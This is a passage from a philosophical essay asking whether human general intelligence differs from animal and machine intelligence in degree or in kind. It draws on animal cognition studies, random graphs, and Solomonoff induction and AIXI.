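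The group also produced tadpoles with eyes, jaws and nostrils in the wrong places. Many became frogs with fairly normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they belonged. Levin counts this as intelligence, which he defines, following the psychologist William James, as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. He compares agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal they can pursue. A cell regulates its own chemistry, a group of cells builds an organ, and a person can work for something that will happen only after her death.

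In "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (2022), Levin also orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanic has to rebuild a clock, but can reset a thermostat by turning a dial. A trainer can reward a dog, and a friend can give a person a reason. Levin regards this as a continuum, and there are intermediate cases. But giving someone a reason differs from turning a dial in more than degree. The human end of his scale looks much like what Negarestani calls sapience, so a critic could accept the scale and still say that something of a different kind appears along it.

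Other arguments for continuity start from human skills. In *Intelligence Socialism*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese opposes what she calls elitism, the view that mathematics and chess are more closely connected to intelligence than carpentry or football. She defends socialism, the view that there is no such divide. She first argues that if we define intelligence by behaviour alone, all skilful behaviour counts as intelligent just because it is skilful. She then extends this to the processes inside the agent, on the principle that similar effects have similar causes.

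This supports hard parochialism less than it may seem to. By skills, Pavese means areas of learned expertise, which excludes basic abilities such as moving a thumb, and she compares experts with one another rather than people with ants. She also starts from the observation that no other species excels in so many fields. Applying the principle about causes to animals would also be risky. A digging wasp measures its burrow before putting in a larva and some prey, which looks like careful planning, but if anything interrupts the wasp, it has to start the whole sequence again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, use this case to distinguish intelligent behaviour from behaviour that only looks intelligent because it is well adapted.

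### The flat picture

Negarestani objects that continuity views in general rely on a "flat picture" of the mind. As Le explains it, this picture matches mental properties one to one with their material basis and allows no qualitative distinctions between them. Negarestani thinks it leads to panpsychism, where "thinking becomes ubiquitous", even in rocks, and the word "mind" no longer explains anything.

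A word can apply to everything and still explain a great deal, though. Every object has a temperature, and physicists can use temperature to explain why ice melts and why engines waste heat because temperatures differ and they know how to measure them. So the trouble with attributing a mind to a rock is that nobody can say what the rock would do differently without one, not that too many things would have minds. This objection applies less to Levin's view, because he specifies what a tissue has to do to count as pursuing a goal, and the drug experiment could have turned out otherwise.

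The objection is stronger when somebody uses a broad sense of "intelligence" to explain a narrow achievement. Saying that an aeroplane moves does not explain how it stays up. Similarly, calling both a flatworm and a mathematician intelligent does not explain how an engineer could get from one to the other.

Negarestani wants to replace the flat picture with a more demanding functionalism. In *Frontiers Of Manipulation*, he describes functions as "multiply realizable while multiply constrained". Someone can make a knife from steel or volcanic glass, but not from butter, and even a steel knife needs a thin edge. He thinks minds have constraints of this sort at several levels of organization. A hard parochialist can agree, because a function can have strict conditions and still come in degrees. A butter knife and a scalpel both meet the conditions for cutting, but the scalpel is sharper. We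 have to look at what humans and animals do to find out whether the human mind differs from animal minds only in degree.

### A general factor in mice and monkeys

Psychologists can look for general intelligence without relying on language. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in human scores. If animals show the same pattern, some sort of generality may be common in nature rather than unique to humans.

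Burkart and colleagues, who reviewed the studies, define general intelligence as reasoning ability and flexible behaviour, which is much less than Negarestani asks for. They distinguish it from *g*, which researchers calculate from test scores.

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, in many studies | Often five: learned fear, avoidance, a maze, smells, navigation | One factor, usually explaining 30–40% of the variation |
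| 30 rhesus macaques | Six, on memory and on reversing a learned choice | One factor, explaining 48% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11, mostly non-social | One general factor |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15, physical and social | Two factors, neither of them general |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 from nearly the same set | One general factor, with an estimated heritability of 53% |
| 23 great apes of four species | Eight, non-social | No general factor |
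| 99 primates of seven species | 17 | No general factor |

The mouse results are the most consistent. Mice with a high *g* were also better at working out how to search a complex maze efficiently, and at inferring by exclusion what an unfamiliar item meant. Training their working memory raised their *g*, mainly by improving their attention. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported a similar factor in a bird, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

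The percentages can mislead, because a first factor always explains some of the variation, even when the tasks are unrelated. If a researcher gives animals k tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation, r, the first factor, calculated in the usual way, explains a share of (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. With five tasks, that share is 20 per cent when the tasks are unrelated, 30 per cent when the correlation is 0.125, and 40 per cent when it is 0.25. Yet at a correlation of 0.25, an animal's score on one task accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another.

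Small samples make this worse, since chance correlations raise the first factor's share. According to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, such studies often use fewer than 20 animals, and in each of three earlier studies, between 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. In 2020, Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of about 0.19. The macaque figure may also reflect age, since the study was about ageing and tested monkeys from under 15 to over 29 years old. If old age impairs every ability, the scores will rise and fall together even if the abilities have nothing else in common.

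Comparisons between species give stronger results. In one analysis of 24 groups of non-human primates across nine kinds of task, a single general factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. Great apes ranked above all the others. This supports Darwin's picture of a graded series, but only below humans, because the analysis did not include them.

Even perfect data of this kind would not settle whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017), replying to Burkart and colleagues, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and deny that it warrants conclusions about how animals think. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is. A hundred people with identical abilities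 would show no *g*, because their scores would not differ, but each could still have a wide range of abilities. When the researchers who tested 106 chimpanzees gave the same tasks to 105 two-year-old children, they found three factors in the children's scores and no general one. The same factor can also come from different sources. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the common suggestion that animals solve many test problems by association while humans look for rules.

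The mutualism model, an explanation of *g* that Burkart and colleagues discuss, should interest hard parochialists more than *g* itself does, because it explains how connections between specialized abilities could produce something that looks general. In this model, a child starts with separate abilities that help one another develop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory and vocabulary each settle at their own limit plus a fifth of the other's level. A child whose limits are both 10 will reach 12.5 in each. A second child, with a memory limit of 14 and the same vocabulary limit, will reach about 16.7 in memory and 13.3 in vocabulary. Her better memory has given her a larger vocabulary, so in a class of such children the two scores will be correlated although no general ability exists.

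### Relations between relations

In their 2008 article "Darwin's Mistake", Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that human brains evolved gradually, but argue that human and animal minds work very differently. They think many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans can reason about relations between relations, and about the roles that things play in them.

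A robot blocking a person and a person blocking a robot involve the same two things and the same relation, with the roles reversed. Someone who understands this can also see that a fallen tree blocks a river as a parked lorry blocks a road, although trees do not look like lorries. One view is that explaining such abilities requires something close to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system, which human minds approximate much more closely than animal minds do.

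The standard test is relational matching. An experimenter shows an animal a sample of two identical shapes, AA, and rewards it for choosing another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the sample is EF, the mixed pair is correct. Neither choice contains a shape from the sample, so the animal apparently has to compare the relation in one pair with the relation in another.

Baboons and pigeons had passed versions of this test before 2008, often with arrays of 16 icons instead of pairs. Penn and his co-authors proposed a simpler explanation, that the animals were matching the amount of variety in the arrays. Entropy measures this variety, and is zero bits for 16 identical icons and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for 16 different ones. An animal that can tell a uniform array from a varied one could pass without a concept of sameness. The baboons did worse with fewer icons, as this explanation predicts.

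Later results made the claim harder to defend. In 2011, Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six baboons had learned to match pairs after very long training. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained two hooded crows only to match individual features such as colour and shape. The crows then chose correctly among pairs without training in matching relations. A sceptic can still argue that the crows responded to entropy, since AA has zero bits and CD has one, but the difference is now small. A better test would involve roles, as in the tree and the lorry, and there is much less evidence that animals can pass such a test.

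The commentators Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued instead that people get much of this ability from learning words for relations. Experiments with chimpanzees partly support this view. Chimpanzees that had learned to pair one plastic token with "same" and another with "different" could match relations even with no tokens present, while chimpanzees without this training generally failed. The tokens may help by giving the animal an object that stands for each relation. If AA and BB both bring the "same" token to mind, the animal only has to match one token with another.

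José Luis Bermúdez asked whether the hypothesis of Penn and his co-authors explains the gap or only redescribes it. They did suggest a mechanism, the one used in LISA, a computer model that Holyoak helped to develop. LISA activates the units for a role and for the thing that fills it at the same moment, so it can represent who is blocking whom. If animals lack something like this, the gap is qualitative, because a bigger memory or sharper eyes would not close it. But the missing mechanism would be a way of timing signals, which a hard parochialist could reasonably call a basic ability.

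### Finding a toy in a rectangular room

Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke studied toddlers to learn what allows a mind to combine two kinds of knowledge. In experiments they published in 1994 and 1996, a child between 18 and 24 months old watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room. A parent then covered the child's eyes and turned her around several times until she was disoriented.

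If all the walls are white, a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right looks exactly like the diagonally opposite corner, so the shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. The toddlers searched these two about equally often, so they were using the shape of the room. Hermer and Spelke then made one short wall blue, which is enough to tell the two corners apart. Adults immediately used the blue wall, but the toddlers kept dividing their searches between the same two corners, as rats had done in similar experiments. In other tasks, the toddlers could use colour to find things.

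Spelke and her colleagues concluded that toddlers have separate systems for the shape of a space and for the objects in it, and that language later connects the two systems. A phrase like "left of the blue wall" combines information from both in one thought. In 1999, they tested this by having adults repeat recorded speech while they searched. These adults ignored the blue wall, as toddlers do, but adults who repeated a rhythm by clapping did not. Children who could use the words "left" and "right" also tended to be more successful.

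If only language can combine the ability to see shapes with the ability to recognize colours, that would be a serious problem for hard parochialism. Both abilities are clearly basic, so integrating even two basic abilities would require something that is not basic.

However, the results depended on details of the experiment. In 2002, Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe varied the size of the room. Young children who ignored the coloured wall in a room of 4 by 6 feet used it in one of 8 by 12 feet, though their vocabulary was presumably the same in both. One possible reason is that children give more weight to distant landmarks, which are more useful for finding one's way. In 2007, Alexandra Twyman and her colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds could use the wall even in a small room after a few practice trials elsewhere. Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe then showed that adults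 could use it while repeating speech if they were given clearer instructions beforehand.

Fish are an even more direct counterexample. In 2002, Valeria Sovrano and her colleagues put redtail splitfins, a small freshwater species, in a rectangular tank with one blue wall. The fish used both the shape of the tank and the colour of the wall to find the right corner, and no one has suggested that they used inner speech to do it.

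Language may still help. Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged among deaf schoolchildren from the 1970s onwards, and the first group of signers never developed consistent ways of signing left and right. Jennie Pyers and her colleagues tested them as adults in 2010, alongside younger signers who had learned a more developed version of the language. The younger signers were better at finding an object after being disoriented in a room with one coloured wall. Both groups were adults from the same community, so immaturity is unlikely to explain the difference, though they may have differed in schooling. Taken together, all these experiments most plausibly show that minds can combine shape and colour in several ways, some without language, and that language makes the combination easier and more reliable.

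### When more of the same makes something new

Adding more of the same can give a system new powers, as the machine with two counters shows. In random graphs, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960, gradually adding edges produces a new property at a definite point.

We can link random pairs among a million points, or nodes, varying only c, the average number of links per node. A cluster is a set of nodes that one can travel between by following links. With c = 0.5, there are 250,000 links, since each link belongs to two nodes. A typical node has on average 0.5 other nodes one link away, 0.25 two links away, and so on. Counting the node itself, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the average node belongs to a cluster of about two. Even the largest cluster usually contains only a few dozen of the million nodes.

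With c = 1.5, the numbers grow at each step instead of shrinking: 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. They keep growing until they begin to run out of new nodes. To find how large the biggest cluster becomes, let S be the share of all nodes that belong to it. A node is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads there. It has c links on average, so on average cS of them lead into the cluster. In a large random graph, the probability of having none when the average is cS is e^(−cS). The share outside is therefore

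1 − S = e^(−cS), or S = 1 − e^(−cS).

For c = 0.5, the only solution is S = 0. For c = 1.5, the relevant solution is S ≈ 0.58, because e^(−1.5 × 0.58) is about 0.42. Increasing the number of links from 250,000 to 750,000 is thus enough to put about 580,000 nodes in one cluster. The change begins at c = 1. The largest cluster already holds about 18 per cent of the nodes at 1.1 links per node, and about 80 per cent at 2.

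The engineer has only added more links of the same kind, placed at random as before, yet a message can now cross most of the system, which was impossible earlier. Someone who watched her raise c from 0.1 to 0.9 and saw only tiny clusters would have been wrong to predict that more links would never connect the whole. A hard parochialist can use this example against critics who infer from animals' lack of reasoning that reasoning must need a special component. It also fits Darwin's suggestion that abstraction appeared once other faculties had become strong enough.

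The graph example also supports part of the critic's case. Adding nodes while keeping c at 0.5 will never produce a cluster that spans a sizeable share of the graph, however many nodes there are. An increase in quantity is enough only if it is an increase in connections, and an engineer who keeps giving the delivery robot new abilities without connecting them may only be adding nodes. The hard parochialist also can't claim that the connected graph differs from the unconnected one only in degree, because in addition to more links it has a large cluster, which the unconnected one lacks altogether.

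"Different in kind" can mean that the whole has a new property, as the graph does above one link per node. It can also mean that there is a qualitative gap, which more of the same would not close, as with the finite-state machines that needed a counter. If Penn and his co-authors are right about roles, they have found a new property, but this doesn't establish a qualitative gap. Role-governed reasoning might appear when ordinary neural connections become dense enough, or it might need a mechanism that no other animal has.

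We can't determine from the graph whether the difference is one of degree or of kind, and we shouldn't treat the graph as a model of the brain. We know what c measures in a graph and can calculate where the change begins, but nobody has identified the corresponding quantity in a mind. Until somebody does, a hard parochialist has little more basis for saying that a machine is just below the threshold than for saying that it needs a few more abilities.

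## The claim that inductive learning is enough

A hard parochialist who cannot say how many abilities a machine needs could instead name one ability through which it would acquire the rest. Induction is an obvious choice. A machine that learned well enough from past cases might learn to find its way around, to talk and eventually to do science, without anyone building these abilities separately. Negarestani attacks this idea in the appendix to *Intelligence and Spirit*, at greater length than he attacks any other version of the sufficiency assumption. In an essay version of the appendix, published by the journal Glass Bead, he tries to refute the inductivists on their own assumptions. His targets range from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic to the theories of Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter, the most ambitious accounts of what induction could do.

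### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a predictor should consider every program that could have produced the data, and should give short programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the theory in its modern form. Let x be the bits (0s and 1s) seen so far, p a program written in bits, |p| its length, and U a universal machine, which can run any program. The prior probability of x is

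M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print x, whatever U prints afterwards. Each program counts only up to the bit that completes x. An extra bit halves a program's weight, just as it halves the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but we can do the calculation by hand for a toy machine that has only these:

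| Program | What it prints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000… | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1111… | 1/4 |
| 100 | 0101… | 1/8 |
| 101 | 1010… | 1/8 |
| 11, then any n bits | Those n bits | 2^(−(n + 2)) |

Suppose the machine has printed 0101. Program 100, with a weight of 1/8, prints this, and so does program 110101, which copies the four bits and has a weight of 1/64. So M(0101) = 9/64. If the next bit is 0, program 100 still fits, and the copying program is now one bit longer, so M(01010) = 1/8 + 1/128 = 17/128. The probability of a 0 is therefore 17/128 ÷ 9/64 = 17/18, or about 94 per cent. The remaining 1/18 comes from the possibility that the bits followed no pattern. After ten alternating bits, the probability of a break in the pattern falls to 1 in 1,026.

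If this method uses a universal machine, and the data come from any source whose probabilities a program could calculate, then with probability 1 its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The source might be a biased coin, or it might involve no chance at all, like the binary digits of pi.

The reason is that every such source has some weight, w, in the sum, so M(x) is always at least w times the probability that the source gives to x. We can measure a predictor's loss on each bit as −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. The loss is one bit for a 50/50 guess and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. However long the sequence is, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of a computable rival with weight w by at most −log₂ w. On the toy machine, the alternating program has weight 1/8, so the predictor loses at most three bits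 in total on an endlessly alternating sequence.

### Adding actions and rewards

A predictor that only watches a sequence has no use for its predictions. In 2000, Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it with these symbols:

- aₜ is the agent's action at step t.
- eₜ is what it then perceives, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1.
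- ν is a possible environment, a rule that gives the probability of each series of perceptions for each series of actions.
- w(ν) is the environment's prior weight. The usual choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν.
- ξ is the mixture of all computable environments (in a slightly extended sense of "computable"), each with its weight: ξ = Σ w(ν)ν.
- π is a policy, a rule that chooses an action after any history of actions and perceptions.
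- γₜ is how much a reward at step t counts. These numbers have a finite sum.
- V(π, ν) is the value of a policy in an environment, which is the expected total of γₜrₜ divided by the sum of all the γₜ.

AIXI is the policy π with the highest V(π, ξ). If it controlled the delivery robot, it would consider every computable account of how the building responds to the robot's movements. It would weight each account by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, then choose the plan with the highest expected reward.

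Shane Legg and Hutter later defined the intelligence of a policy as Σ w(ν)V(π, ν), its weighted average performance across all these environments. By this definition, no policy is more intelligent than AIXI. That does not mean AIXI has general intelligence in Negarestani's sense, since the definition does not include judging, negotiating or revising one's values. A defender could answer that AIXI would learn to negotiate or construct theories wherever doing so brought enough reward. Even so, AIXI relies on more than induction, because somebody has to supply the rewards and the agent has to plan.

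### Hume's problem and the reliability of memory

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The delivery robot has found the third-floor corridor crowded on forty noons, but it cannot deduce that there will be a crowd tomorrow, because all forty observations are consistent with the corridor being empty then. It also cannot justify the prediction by arguing that regularities have usually continued, because that assumes they will keep doing so. Calling a crowd probable does not help if "probable" means frequent so far, because the robot still needs a reason to expect the frequency to hold. Negarestani concludes that we have no inductive knowledge of the future, not even uncertain knowledge, and calls this a "clear refutation" of the purely inductive model of general intelligence.

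Solomonoff's guarantee does not answer Hume, since it assumes a computable source. Sterkenburg describes a view common among Bayesians that nobody can have more than such a conditional guarantee, because a learner's prior expresses assumptions that are adequate in some circumstances but that nobody can justify absolutely. A defender can also draw on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that induction might fail but argued that it would succeed if any method did. The limit on the extra losses of Solomonoff's predictor gives a version of this argument, because it holds for every sequence, including those from sources that no program could describe. If some computable predictor does well on a sequence, Solomonoff's will do nearly as well.

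Hume's argument also applies to people. A human courier who expects a crowd tomorrow cannot justify this any better than the robot can, so if lacking a justification ruled out general intelligence, nobody would be generally intelligent. Other methods would not supply a justification either. On Negarestani's own account, deduction adds nothing to the content of its premises, and any method that does add content can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Even if Hume showed that nobody can justify induction, a critic who claims that induction is not sufficient for general intelligence still has to find something that generally intelligent agents can do and an inductive learner cannot.

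Negarestani extends the doubt from the future to the past. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" an unreal past. The Glass Bead essay adds a version from Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, who write on the foundations of physics. Someone looks at a partly deflated ball and remembers it fully inflated. Her memory is a present state of her nervous system, and the same state could occur in a universe where the ball had never been inflated. Similarly, the robot's log of forty crowded noons could be wrong.

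The robot could compare its log with camera footage, or allow for a certain rate of errors. This would not satisfy Russell, because the footage is also a present record, but people have only present records too. The objection does apply to an idealization in Solomonoff's theory, which gives the learner every past bit without error. A real machine must store records and detect faults in them, but these are engineering requirements that computers already meet fairly well.

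### Green, grue and the language of the learner

Nelson Goodman's puzzle is about which regularity to project into the future. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds first observed in 2050 or later.

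The case for rejecting "grue" because its definition is more complicated and mentions a date depends on which words we start with. If we had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, we would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that no rule about the form of a hypothesis can pick out the right one. He thought we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that we have used it in past predictions. Negarestani infers that a machine with a purely formal model of induction cannot tell the lawful generalization from its rival.

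We can reproduce the puzzle on the toy machine by changing one program. Suppose program 100 now prints 0101 and then 1s for ever. After 0101, the machine now gives probability 17/18 to a 1 instead of to a 0. The data and the rule that favours short programs are the same, so the prediction changed only because the programming language did.

If the fifth bit is 0, the modified program is eliminated because its prediction was wrong. A universal machine would also have a longer program that alternates forever, and that program would soon dominate the predictions. So a poor language delays learning but doesn't prevent it, though in Goodman's example the delay would last until 2050.

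Goodman's puzzle is evidence that a learner needs not only data and logic but also an initial preference for some patterns over others. This counts against the purest form of inductivism, but animals have such preferences too. Rats readily learn to avoid a taste they experienced before becoming ill, but are much worse at learning to avoid a light and noise that came before the illness. A hard parochialist can therefore add such preferences to the machine without going beyond basic abilities.

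### When the choice of machine matters

Solomonoff's followers usually reply that the choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator. If the translator is c bits long, no program needs to grow by more than c bits. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit by at most a constant.

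But the constant can be arbitrarily large. If the shortest program on some machine is longer than a million bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than a million mistakes. A robot making one prediction a second could spend more than eleven days making mistakes without violating the guarantee.

Negarestani argues that this makes the formal defence of simplicity circular. Solomonoff's method measures a hypothesis's simplicity by program length and is guaranteed to succeed if the source is computable, so the theory assumes computability in both its definition of simplicity and its guarantee. The circularity arises when somebody offers the guarantee as proof that the world favours simple hypotheses. The guarantee itself is an ordinary conditional theorem and isn't circular.

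Sterkenburg identifies a further problem with that proof. Feeding the machine bits that do not come from a fair coin can produce the same class of priors, and then a program's weight no longer depends only on its length. The predictions are reliable because every computable source has some weight, and the proof does not use the preference for short programs.

A bad choice of machine can permanently harm AIXI's performance. Suppose the delivery robot has so far waited by the lift and expects an average reward of 0.2 if it stays there. Delivering parcels might bring an average reward of up to 1. The robot's prior gives a probability of 10/11 to an environment where leaving the lift means never receiving reward again, and 1/11 to the usual mixture of environments. Leaving is then worth at most 10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1, or about 0.09, so the robot stays. As long as it stays, both possibilities predict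 the same experiences, so nothing it observes can change the probabilities.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. This prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. They describe a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, in which AIXI could get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. With suitable weights, a policy of doing nothing can also score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. These results show that Hutter's own theory depends on an arbitrary choice of prior.

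The problem comes from combining prediction with action. Solomonoff's predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can correct itself, whereas AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. The obvious remedy is to make AIXI explore. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. An agent using this method picks one possible environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The robot would then eventually leave the lift.

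Exploration can lead to permanent mistakes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a paper on AIXI, concludes that no universal model can always learn to do as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. If one of two unmarked doors locks forever behind anyone who enters, a newcomer can't work out which to choose, however intelligent they are. Humans face the same limit, so it isn't evidence of a gap between them and AIXI. The dogmatic prior is better evidence that prediction and reward are not enough, because children do explore. But rats explore too, and a hard parochialist can include exploration among the basic abilities.

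### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap that no inductive method could satisfy two reasonable conditions. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Sterkenburg gives a short proof:

1. Suppose there is a computable learner that satisfies both conditions.
2. Before each bit, calculate the learner's probability that the bit will be 1.
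3. If that probability is above 1/2, make the bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
4. A program can carry out these steps, because the learner is computable. The resulting sequence is therefore computable too.
5. The learner never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never detects the pattern, contrary to the first condition.

We can try this on a simple learner that adds one to the number of 1s it has seen, then divides by the number of bits it has seen plus two.

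| Bits so far | Learner's probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates, which a person would notice at once. The learner misses the pattern because it counts 1s and ignores their order. An engineer could add a program that detects alternation, but however she improved the learner, repeating the procedure would produce another sequence that it could not predict.

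Solomonoff's predictor avoids the contradiction because it is not computable. To calculate M(x) exactly, we would have to know which programs eventually print x and which run forever without doing so, and no general procedure can determine this. A program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right prediction, but nobody can tell at a given moment how far off they are. If the robot uses a computable rule to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it, the whole robot becomes a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction, and that every learner we could build must have a bias that suits some situations and not others.

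The argument refutes the idea of a machine that can learn everything, but it applies to any computable predictor, whether or not it is purely inductive. A machine that also used deduction, invented explanations and consulted its colleagues would still be a computable predictor if its colleagues were computable, and an engineer could in principle construct a sequence that the whole group would fail to predict. If human thinking is computable, the same is true of us. General intelligence therefore cannot require universal learning unless human thinking goes beyond what computers can do, and Negarestani does not accept that it does.

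Negarestani makes a related argument from Gödel's theorem. He says that a purely inductive machine could never settle certain arithmetical statements about its own methods, and that a model with several methods of inquiry would have avoided the problem. But Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, whatever mixture of methods the system represents. *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), Triple Ampersand's review of the book, complains that it defends a computational view of mind without treating undecidability properly, which seems fair, at least on this point.

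### Prediction and causes

In his lecture, Negarestani claims that statistical computation "does not have any causal explanatory power". He argues from Boltzmann's account of gases, which got its direction in time from an added assumption and not from the statistics. He generalizes from this case that statistics appear to reveal causes only when somebody has described the starting conditions in terms that already distinguish earlier from later.

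He may be right about Boltzmann, but his argument from there to AI is weak. He connects the two by saying that inductive computation grew out of information theory, which grew out of statistical physics. But a method need not share the faults of the theories it came from, and a delivery robot can record the order of events without any assumption that time has a direction in the universe at large. The argument would also apply well beyond machine learning, because if relying on the direction of time made causal explanations illegitimate, a courier could not say that a vase broke because she dropped it.

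There is much firmer support for the narrower claim that statistics alone do not determine what causes what. Suppose a light above a door is on half the time and the door is locked half the time. Let X be 1 when the light is on and Y be 1 when the door is locked. If X and Y agree 90 per cent of the time, both are 1 in 45 per cent of observations, both are 0 in 45 per cent, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 5 per cent.

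These figures fit equally well whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light, with the control failing a tenth of the time in either case. But if someone switches the light on by hand, the door will be locked with probability 0.9 if the light controls the lock, and only 0.5 if the lock controls the light, because the switch then has no effect on the lock. A million more observations would not help the robot decide between the two arrangements, because both predict the same observations. Preferring the shorter program would not help much either, since the two programs would be about equally long.

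Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost all causal models in a very wide class, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data leave some effects of interventions undetermined. A learner can sometimes still work out these effects if it has reliable assumptions about the causal structure, such as that only the light could influence the lock, but the observations do not supply those assumptions.

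A robot that can reach the switch has an easier method. If it switches the light on ten times and finds the door locked nine times, that result is about forty times more likely if the light controls the lock than if it does not, because (0.9⁹ × 0.1) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40. The robot has still learned this by induction, from ten cases. The theorem therefore shows that passive observation is not enough, but it does not rule out learning from experience. AIXI could run this experiment, unless its prior led it to avoid the switch. Even a learner that cannot act may have access to reports of experiments, as a language model does when it trains on scientific papers.

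### Several modes of inquiry

Negarestani's remedy, which he calls "epistemic multimodality", is for a model of general intelligence to combine induction with deduction, abduction and an understanding of meaning. Abduction is proposing a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. For example, a courier who finds nobody at a desk may suspect that the address is wrong. She deduces that if it is, the name on the parcel will not match the one on the desk, and then she checks. According to Le's summary of the appendix, people seldom use induction alone, but nobody yet fully understands how our methods of inquiry fit together.

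Solomonoff's theory already covers all of this for an ideal predictor, which has unlimited time. The hypothesis of a wrong address is among its programs from the beginning, the predictor works out the consequences by running the program, and new data change the weights. But a computer that tested a billion 60-bit strings a second would need more than 36 years to get through all of them, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and every additional ten bits multiplies the time by 1,024. A real learner has to think of a few promising hypotheses, choose which observations to make and stop calculating in time to act, and Solomonoff's formula does not specify how to do any of these.

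Some researchers treat the formula as a gold standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this gives them very little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable universal machine. He discusses a 2025 paper in which Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random and found that simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. He thinks this bias may be an important part of why neural networks learn well. But it suits particular kinds of data, and researchers would still have to study where it works and where it fails, even if they called it an approximation to universal induction.

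So the best reason to think that induction is not sufficient is the limits of real learners, not Hume's doubts about justification. This also fits Negarestani's suggestion that general intelligence lies in applying compression selectively, rather than in compression itself. Induction may still explain much of the mind. Triple Ampersand points to predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. The reviewer finds this account of perception convincing and supported by experiments, but thinks that both it and Negarestani's book leave gaps in explaining reasoning.

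None of this counts against a hard parochialist who never relied on induction alone. She can give the robot a useful starting bias, a tendency to explore, a way of testing causes and some rules of thumb for choosing hypotheses. Many animals have something like each of these, so her list still contains only basic abilities. Negarestani needs something that no such list could include, and he proposes meaning. He thinks a preference for simple theories is useful only to an agent who understands the context well enough to judge when simplicity matters, and that a purely formal rule cannot provide that understanding.

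## The objection from language and reasons

Philosophers used language to separate minds from machines long before anyone built a computer. In Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved like a human being, and gave two ways to tell it from a person. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said. Second, it might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from understanding.

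Descartes's explanation was that reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, while a machine's organs need a special arrangement for each particular action. He concluded that, for all practical purposes, no machine could have enough organs to act in all the circumstances of life as reason makes us act. If he was right, an engineer who added abilities to the delivery robot one at a time would never finish.

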